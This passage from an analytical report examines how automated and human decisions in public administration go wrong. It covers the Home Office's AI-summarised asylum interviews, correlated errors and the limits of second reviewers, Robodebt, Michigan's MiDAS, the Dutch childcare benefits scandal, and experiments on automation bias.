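| **Usual cause** | Haste, fatigue, poor training | A wrong rule, or a sound rule applied to bad data | Past cases that were biased or unlike the present ones | Generated text that adds, changes or omits a fact |
| **Spread** | One case, or one official's cases | Every case that meets the same condition | People with similar records | Uneven, with similar failures across many files |
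| **Visibility** | Often plain from the file | Each file looks correct, but totals may look odd | Hard to see in one case, clearer across a group | Hard to see without reading the original text |
| **Explanation** | The official can give reasons, though memory may mislead | An expert can trace the rule | Simple models show their weights, complex ones do not | The model's explanation may not match what produced the text |
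| **Correction** | Reopen the case, retrain the official | Change the rule, then redo past cases | Retrain the model and test it by group | Change the instructions or the model, then test widely |

If a clerk had typed 2,070 instead of 1,450 into Pell's file, Pell would have lost her allowance, but the next claimant's figures would probably have been right. Anyone who compared the form with the screen would have seen the mistake. The rule that ranks the payroll register above the claimant's own figure affects everyone whose former employer has not closed a record. An official who compares Pell's screen with the register won't see the error, because the two match.

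Reading the code doesn't always reveal such an error. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even hand-written systems may contain thousands of intersecting rules, more than a person can keep in mind. A programmer might also understand the ranking rule perfectly without knowing how often employers leave records open.

Errors in a risk score are harder to define than clerical errors. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people with a certain score have misreported their income. If the agency investigates all 100, it will bother 70 people who did nothing wrong, even though the model worked as its designers intended. The model is in error if, among people with that score, the true share is 10 in 100 for cleaners with two jobs and 40 in 100 for everyone else. If the agency investigates only people with high scores, it may not learn how many people with low scores have misreported, and it will then train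 the next model on records with the same gap.

Language models are less predictable than fixed rules. The same model can summarise the same letter differently on two occasions, so an error may disappear when someone tries to reproduce it. But the model can also have a general tendency, such as leaving out dates, that affects thousands of files even though no two contain the same mistake.

### What an asylum summary leaves out

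The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the tool in 2024. In the first, 60 decision makers used the tool and 15 did not. Users reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The department also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

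Technical specialists read every summary before the decision makers saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation does not break this figure down into summaries that contained an invented fact and summaries that left one out. Because of this screening, the pilot could not show how officials would decide when given a bad summary. Even after the screening, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries, although only 26 people answered the survey after the first pilot.

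The responsible minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that the tool went into general use on 27 April 2026 and that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide. This rule is in some tension with the time saving. The blogger Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, since someone who already knows the outline of a case may read the full record faster. But the pilot relied on officials' own reports and did not establish whether they read the transcript faster or read less of it.

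Checks after the launch found more failures. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). They re-examined 56 that had failed or raised doubts, and failed 30. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% of the sample was unfit for use at the first review and 15% at the second. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the margin of error on the 22% is about six percentage points.

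The 22% and the pilot's 9% are only roughly comparable, because the specialists seem to have applied different tests. According to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. The 22% may therefore not include some omissions that would have counted in the pilot.

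The Open Rights Group, which wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. This is an estimate based on the average caseload, since the Home Office has not published how many summaries it produced. A sample of 203 summaries can still give a fair idea of the overall failure rate. But if the estimate is right, officials received almost all the summaries unchecked. In the pilot, the summaries also did not show where in the transcript each fact came from.

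An omission is harder to catch than an invented fact because it gives an attentive reader nothing to look up. Suppose a claimant says on page 31 that soldiers came to her sister's house, and the summary mentions only the threats she received herself. The summary still reads well. The claimant would spot the gap at once, but the Home Office doesn't show her the summary or specifically tell her that it used AI. Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

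Language models may also alter a statement without inventing or dropping a whole event. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made findings sound broader than the original texts did, even when asked to be accurate. A similar change in an asylum file could turn "they sometimes stopped me" into "they stopped her", and an official might later think the claimant had contradicted herself.

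These failure rates are not directly comparable with the 6% of asylum decisions that human officials probably got wrong or handled in serious breach of a special policy. A summary is only one of the things an official reads, and a bad one may do no harm if the official also reads the transcript. The Open Rights Group also reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the tool's record does not show how a current model would perform.

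The Home Office's other tool, which searches its policy notes on claimants' home countries, could spread an error to more cases. If it wrongly described how a country treats deserters, officials might repeat the mistake for every deserter from that country. In the pilot, officials still had to open the full policy note, which would help them catch such mistakes. The Open Rights Group reports that nobody now checks the quality of the text this tool generates.

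Some staff also use AI without permission. Tuckett found evidence that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but checks on the approved tools would not have caught any resulting errors.

### Two hundred errors, scattered or together

*Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause, such as the same rule, model or data source. Two agencies can make the same number of errors on average and still face very different risks if only one agency's errors are correlated.

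Suppose an agency makes *n* decisions and each has a probability *p* of being wrong. The expected number of errors is *np*, whether or not they are correlated. The variance, which measures how widely the number varies around that average, is:

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between errors in any two decisions, which the formula assumes is the same for every pair. It is 0 if an error in one decision doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and 1 if the decisions are either all correct or all wrong. The part before the square brackets is the variance for unrelated errors. It is multiplied by the part inside the brackets to account for the correlation between errors in each decision and the *n* − 1 others.

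With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 2%, the agency should expect 200 errors. If they are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 14, so the agency will usually make between about 170 and 230 errors. If *ρ* is 0.1, the term in square brackets is 1,000.9, the variance rises to about 196,000, and the standard deviation is about 443.

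The number of errors cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 443 around an average of 200 implies many good results and a few very bad ones. For example, if each new version of a program had a one-in-six chance of containing a fault that gets 12% of cases wrong, and otherwise made no mistakes, the average would still be 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, but each version would make either none or about 1,200. The standard deviation would be about 447.

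Human errors can be correlated too, but often within a smaller group. Suppose 100 officials decide 100 cases each. One has misunderstood a rule and another is exhausted, so errors by the same official have a correlation of 0.1, but errors by different officials are uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the number of errors across all 10,000 cases is then only about 46, because the correlation is as strong as before but applies only within each official's 100 cases.

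The value of 0.1 is illustrative and was not measured in any real system. Much smaller correlations still matter in a large agency, because a correlation of 0.001 across all 10,000 decisions would also raise the standard deviation to about 46.

Joan Pell faces a 2% risk of a wrong decision whether a clerk or an AI system decides her case, but the difference matters if she appeals. An appeals office staffed for 200 wrong decisions can cope with 230, but if 1,200 arrive, she may wait months for her allowance.

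Errors that occur together are also easier to find in one respect. If an auditor takes 100 random cases from the faulty version, about 12 will be wrong, probably in similar ways, compared with about two unrelated errors if the errors were independent. This helps only if the auditor can determine the right answer without relying on the source that caused the program's errors.

### When a second check adds little

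Agencies often add a second reviewer to catch errors the first one missed. Suppose 10,000 decisions contain 200 errors and each reviewer misses 20% of the errors they see. The first reviewer misses 40. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second misses eight of those 40, so together they miss 4% of the original 200.

If both reviewers have the same blind spot, the second may miss exactly the same 40 errors as the first. Together they would still miss 20%, and the agency would gain nothing from paying for the second review. Most real pairs probably fall between this case and full independence. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, they jointly miss 0.04 + 0.16*r* of the errors, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 12%, or 24 wrong decisions.

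People acquire the same blind spot when they look at the same thing. If both of Pell's reviewers see a screen with a total of 2,070 euros and neither opens the payroll record, a second signature gives her almost no protection. An asylum reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what it omits. (How well reviewers detect a machine's errors when they do have the evidence is a separate problem.)

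Using a second language model to check the first has the same weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier may therefore help less than an agency hopes.

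The study used standard test questions and a CV-screening task, not benefit files. An agency could check how much its own two models' errors overlap by giving both the same cases with known answers and counting those that both get wrong. Their separate accuracy figures would not show this.

### When officials all make the same mistake

People can make correlated errors too. For years, Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wrongly told people that they could not take certain benefits, including sickness benefit, to other countries in the European Economic Area, although European rules that Norway had adopted allowed it. NAV stopped payments and demanded money back from thousands of people. It also reported some of them for fraud, and courts sent dozens to prison.

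NAV and the government admitted the mistake in October 2019. *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot"), the 2020 report of the official inquiry chaired by the law professor Finn Arnesen, found that ministries, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges had also failed to notice the misreading. The several checks on a fraud accusation were meant to be independent, but most of the people who carried them out started from the same mistaken view of the law, so each confirmed the previous decision.

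The error was in the instruction, so more careful casework would not have helped. An official who checked whether a woman on sickness benefit had spent three weeks in Spain would have found that she had, and might have felt more confident about stopping her money. An official who noticed the error could have overridden the decision in her case, but would have had to challenge or refuse the instruction itself to help everyone else. The National Insurance Court, which hears benefit appeals, began to rule against NAV's interpretation in 2017, but NAV did not correct its practice until 2019.

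Shared working conditions can have a similar, if weaker, effect. The Home Office's 15 asylum units follow a common interview model, which set a target of two hours at the time of Tuckett's survey. More than three-quarters of the decision makers who responded disagreed that this was enough for a thorough interview. The Home Office had also quickly hired more than 800 decision makers during 2023, without assessing them against the skills the job requires. As a result, interview mistakes across the asylum system are unlikely to be independent, and two officials who have never met may both fail to ask about the same part of a claimant's story.

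Decisions in human offices tend to vary somewhat. The gap between the Miami judges was unfair to applicants, but it showed up in the court's records and gave researchers a reason to look closer. If every judge had granted 5% of applications, the records might have looked as if the law was being applied consistently. A program that applies one wrong rule to everybody produces this kind of consistency, and NAV produced it too.

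### Correcting a fault everywhere at once

Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency may find it easier to correct an error by modifying one shared algorithm than by retraining many officials. Pell's agency could change its ranking rule in an afternoon, and from the next morning the software would hold back every claim whose declared income doesn't match the register. To get the same result with thirty officials, the agency would have to write to them, train them and check whether their habits had changed.

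Being able to correct the code is a real advantage of software, but it helps only future claimants unless the agency also reopens old decisions. To do that, the agency must be able to find the people affected. If a rule rejected everyone with an open payroll record, the agency can search for those cases, provided it stored the data it used. If it kept only the final decisions, it may have to review every rejection by hand. Some people will have moved or borrowed money in the meantime, and correcting the code does not reimburse them for the interest.

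A central correction can also introduce a new error across many cases. If the new rule relies too heavily on the claimant's figure, the agency may start to overpay thousands of people at once. A language model may have no single line of code to correct. If the Home Office instructed its tool to include every mention of relatives, the tool might leave out something else to keep the summaries short. Specialists would have to test many new summaries, including those for cases the old version had handled well.

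A fault is easy to correct only once managers accept that it exists. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept issuing unlawful debts for years, even though a government can switch off a program far faster than it can retrain staff. NAV, Norway's welfare agency, only had to interpret the law differently to stop its own mistake and needed no new software, but this still took about two years from the first tribunal rulings.

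## How wrong decisions passed human checks

Inquiries and courts have examined three failures of automated administration in unusual detail: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the MiDAS unemployment system in Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. People could have stopped the harm in each case, but not always in the same way. To separate a software fault from a bad policy, it helps to ask whether the agency would still have wronged people if its software had worked exactly as its designers intended. Robodebt would still have wronged people, which points to a bad policy.

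### Robodebt: turning an average into a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in it. The totals that employers report to the tax office cover longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used those totals to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. Its software spread each total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

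Suppose a shop assistant earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then gets no shifts but stays on the shop's books. He claims a benefit for the last 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. His employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden A$500 every time he claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real test), the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. With a 10% penalty, he is billed A$2,860 even though he owes nothing.

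Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight. But many people on benefits have casual or part-time jobs, where pay can vary from one fortnight to the next. According to the policy blog Austaxpolicy, Australia has amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage such work. The law also required the department to use actual fortnightly income, so an average alone could not establish a debt.

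### Fewer officials, and a new burden of proof

Officials had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the public inquiry's account of the earlier practice, in which compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and could demand information from employers. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and the predicted savings depended on most of them being handled online without an official.

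Recipients now had to disprove the debt. They received a letter saying the tax office's figures differed from theirs and asking them to confirm or update their income. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software treated the average as correct. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep. A witness quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* said this made clients prove their innocence, whereas Centrelink, the department's benefits service, had previously checked that a debt existed before sending a notice.

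The method was faulty even when people applied it. Staff matched the data and raised debts manually until July 2016, according to *Handling of personal information*, a report by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC. The Royal Commission found that an early pilot had alarming results, which implied that at full scale 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The managers in charge measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and went ahead.

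In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. A summary of the complaint listed several faults in the system, such as counting the same income twice when it misidentified an employer. According to the summary, instructions from above also made it hard for compliance officers to correct errors, and they could not check the software's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response in under 15 minutes that did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some were valid.

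The instruction not to look at earlier evidence prevented officials from overriding wrong decisions. An official who knew that the shop assistant's payslips were on file could have cancelled his debt if the department had let her use them. She could have corrected double-counted income, a software fault, in the same way. But the averaging rule was working as intended, and it would have kept producing unlawful debts for other people until someone with authority over the scheme stopped it.

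### What happened to the legal warnings

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. In February 2015, Human Services told two ministers that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

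The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The committee approved a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through what became Robodebt. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, sets out these events in long extracts from the Royal Commission's report. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal obstacle had disappeared.

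The scheme continued despite outside review. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021), noted that the government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. A recipient who won at the tribunal might escape the debt, but other people kept receiving letters.

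The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman's office the 2014 legal advice and newer advice. The Royal Commission found that the newer advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. The department also falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the Royal Commission concluded that the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" by avoiding the question of legality. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, questioned averaging in September 2019. That November, the government conceded a test case.

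These checks failed because officials did not refuse to go ahead, even though some already knew about the legal doubts. Those who had written the warnings could not make anyone act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments either finalise draft legal advice or record why they did not, with a three-month limit at Social Services. Like Germany's remonstration procedure, this would show who chose to go ahead, but it would not force that person to stop.

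### The bill for Robodebt

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later cancelled the debts and promised refunds. In 2021, Murphy approved a further settlement of A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

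The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to it. The government settled before a court decided the claim. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved payments of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed sum of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

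The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly this amount, so the figure probably includes about A$1 billion that the government had claimed but never collected.

Few individuals have faced consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four others, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

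### MiDAS: fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, more than 20,000 of them without staff involvement. The agency could then impose quadruple penalties, the highest in the country, and take the money from wages and tax refunds, as Government Technology reported.

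One cause was the averaging of income, which had also produced errors in Australia. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency sometimes spread them evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including those in which she claimed unemployment benefit. This rule produced errors even when the software applied it correctly. There may also have been software faults. Appeal rulings and internal records suggested problems with the data that the agency had transferred from a 30-year-old mainframe, though officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

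The agency later reviewed its findings in stages:

| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Whole review, August 2017 | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The public broadcaster WKAR (2017) reported the 70% figure. Michigan Building Trades' later article, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), gives the exact number of cases in the whole review, but its figure of 85% reversed does not fit the other counts.

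The 93% error rate applies only to MiDAS findings that no official had handled, though it is often quoted as the rate for everything the system flagged, for example in The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*. Comparing it with the 47.5% does not show that staff prevented about half of the errors.

The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Staff who approved every accusation without reading it would still have a lower reversal rate than the computer if their cases happened to include more real fraud. The comparison could also make the staff look worse than they were, because the review covered fraud findings that the agency had issued and not the false accusations that staff had already thrown out. To measure what the staff contributed, the agency would have had to send similar cases to both routes at random and record every flag that an official rejected.

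The 47.5% is alarming even without a comparison, because officials had been involved in these cases and nearly half of the fraud findings were still wrong by the agency's own later judgement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. An official who accepted the average as evidence could have checked the arithmetic carefully and still accused an innocent person. But the 47.5% was an interim figure, covering only about half of the 28,000 cases in that group. A reversal also means only that the reviewers did not find fraud, and the person might still have received too much by mistake.

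Most objections that became public came from outside the agency. Claimants appealed and sued. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin called for a full review, arguing that fully automated fraud findings violated federal law. The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, and a 2017 agreement in a federal lawsuit codified the changes. The agency dropped criminal charges against 186 people and began refunding $20.8 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay a further $20 million.

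### The Dutch risk score

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive an allowance towards its cost, a different benefit from the child benefit discussed earlier. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance and sets the final amount later. Over several years, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros.

The process included a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model learned from past applications that officials had labelled correct or incorrect. According to the privacy association IAPP, it used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials then manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications.

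The reviewers knew that the model had selected an application, but not why its score was high. An official who sees only a high score has to search for anything that might be wrong, and may start to mistake an ordinary gap in the parent's paperwork for fraud. If she knew that a missing signature had raised the score, she could look for the signature and close the file. She also can't object to the use of nationality if nobody has told her that it affected the score. Reviewers therefore need, among other things, access to the reasons for a recommendation.

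Errors could also be correlated because a high score repeated an earlier suspicion. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, the tax authority kept a blacklist of about a quarter of a million people, some of whom were on it because of an anonymous tip. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reports that being on the list raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefits. A reviewer who found the parent's name on the blacklist might think the listing confirmed the score, when it had helped to produce the score.

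The model selected poor families far more often than others. According to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below 20,000 euros. This alone does not prove that the scores were inaccurate, since low-income parents received larger allowances and so could receive larger overpayments. The use of nationality is easier to judge. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the Dutch privacy regulator called the processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". The regulator later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

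The model did not decide what a parent had to repay. BTW Media warns against applying the regulator's findings to every file. Many parents came under suspicion in another way, when investigators targeted a childminding agency and the tax authority stopped the allowances of the families who used it.

### All or nothing

People chose the rule that ruined many of the families. The law required parents to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. The tax authority interpreted it to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing. Suppose childcare cost 10,000 euros in a year, the allowance covered 9,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only 900 of the 1,000 euros she owed. Under this all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to return all 9,000 euros.

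A perfect risk model would not have helped this mother, because her file contained a real mistake. The model would have flagged it, and a careful reviewer would have confirmed it. Overriding a decision could protect parents whom the authority had accused because of a lost document or a wrong figure, but she needed someone to reject the rule itself.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly in stopping one group of parents' allowances and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Like the 2014 legal advice in Australia, her memo was a clear written objection that managers could ignore. In 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

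Officials who disliked the all-or-nothing rule also had weak grounds for calling it unlawful, because the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, had upheld it for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the existing law allowed the authority to reduce an allowance in proportion to what a parent had failed to pay. Until then, an official who demanded only the missing amount would have departed from an interpretation the court had approved.

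A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. A second inquiry reported in 2024 that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice" (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). It criticised parliament, the courts and the government, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

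## How reviewers respond to a machine's recommendation

Experiments give more direct evidence of how people respond to a machine's recommendation than Michigan's records of reversed fraud findings do. Researchers can control the recommendation and watch what people do with it, whereas the records don't show how staff treated the software's accusations when they first saw them. People sometimes accept a recommendation too readily, sometimes distrust it too much, and sometimes believe it only when it suits them. Findings differ on which of these is most common.

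### Weighing the recommendation against the file

Suppose the software at Joan Pell's agency is wrong in 5% of the cases where it recommends rejecting a claim. Before Pell opens a file, the odds are 19 to 1 that the recommendation is right. She then finds a letter saying that the tenant's evening job has ended. Suppose 60% of the files where the software is wrong contain such a letter, compared with 1% of those where it is right. The letter is 60 times as common when the software is wrong, so the odds are now 60 to 19 that this recommendation is wrong. That is a probability of about 76%, so she should override it.

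A weaker clue would not justify an override. If the file contains only a complaint that the agency has got the tenant's income wrong, and such complaints appear in 40% of the wrong rejections and 10% of the right ones, the probability of an error rises from 5% to about 17%. The official then has good reason to call the tenant, but if she has to decide on the spot, she will be right more often if she accepts the recommendation.

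Evidence counts this way only if the software has not already used it, so the high-risk flag on Pell's screen is not a second reason to reject her.

Few officials do this arithmetic, but it gives a standard for judging what they do. Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. An official makes an *error of commission* if she reads Pell's letter and still rejects the claim because the software recommended rejection. She makes an *error of omission* if she overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it.

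*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which people prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. But in a series of experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to what a reviewer does. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

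The third distortion is *selective adherence*, in which reviewers follow machine advice when it matches what they already believe and discount it otherwise. An official who thinks that cleaners often hide second jobs may find the 2,070 euros convincing in Pell's case, but look for another explanation when the software produces the same figure for a teacher.

### When a review adds errors

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine whether a review reduces errors. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is:

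*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term counts the machine's errors that the reviewer leaves in place, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer introduces.

Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. Officials reviewing the decisions correct 40% of the errors, which leaves 300, but they also override 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285. The total after review is 585 errors, 85 more than without it.

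With these values of *p* and *h*, the review reduces errors only if *f* is below about 2.1%, because 2.1% of 9,500 is about 200, the number of errors the officials correct. More generally, *f* must be less than *h* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). At an error rate of 5%, an official must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. By this standard, the letter in Pell's file is a good enough reason to override the output, but the complaint is not.

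The more accurate the software, the harder it is to improve on:

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Corrected if *h* is 40% | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | about 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | about 0.4% |

A review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 200 of the officials' 485 overrides were right, or 41%.

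The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may not. The 200 corrected errors might be wrongful rejections, and the 285 new ones might be payments to people slightly over the income limit. An agency that considers a wrongful rejection at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment could then reasonably prefer the result with the review. The formula also assumes that an override turns a wrong answer into a right one, but when the decision is an amount of money, an official can replace one wrong figure with another.

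Automation bias lowers both *h* and *f*, because officials change fewer outputs, whether right or wrong. Unwarranted distrust tends to raise both. Selective adherence may do harm without changing either average. Suppose that half of the 500 wrong outputs concern tenants with foreign names, and that officials correct 20% of those and 60% of the others. Overall, *h* is still 40%, but 200 tenants with foreign names are left with a wrong decision, compared with 100 other tenants.

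Most experiments do not measure *h* and *f* directly, because they record whether people followed the advice but not what the right decision was. An agency that wants to know *h* and *f* for its own staff has to measure them.

### Advice that fits what people already think

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias and selective adherence. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. If people defer to machines in particular, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert, but the 605 participants in the first experiment did not.

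The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the group that matters most here, and found no automation bias and, this time, no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but testing it would require a similar group from before the scandal. The officials may also have recognised what the experiment was about and answered carefully, whereas officials rushing through real claims would have no such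 cue.

The comparison with a human expert also limits what the result means for someone like Pell, because it measures only whether people defer more to machines than to other people. If officials accepted bad advice from software and from colleagues equally often, Pell would still lose her allowance, but the experiment would show no automation bias.

Police officers in the Netherlands also preferred advice that fitted their views. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave them short descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to choose between two places from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

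The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place their colleagues would think of first. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape in a fast car on the motorway. The system recommended the place near the motorway to some participants and the other place to the rest. About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one case, which gave 294 decisions to analyse.

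The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. When the system gave no explanation, their average rating was 5.26 for advice that matched police intuition and 4.73 for advice that went against it. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, although this link only just reached statistical significance.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This overstates their results, since officers also rated advice that contradicted them above the middle of the scale. The gap between the ratings for confirming and contradicting advice could also be partly due to chance. Among officers who got no explanation, those whose advice confirmed their view reported more general trust in technology than those whose advice contradicted it, by just under 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.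 That difference is about as large as the gap in the ratings. The researchers doubt that it mattered much, and point out that the advice itself may have changed how officers answered the question about technology.

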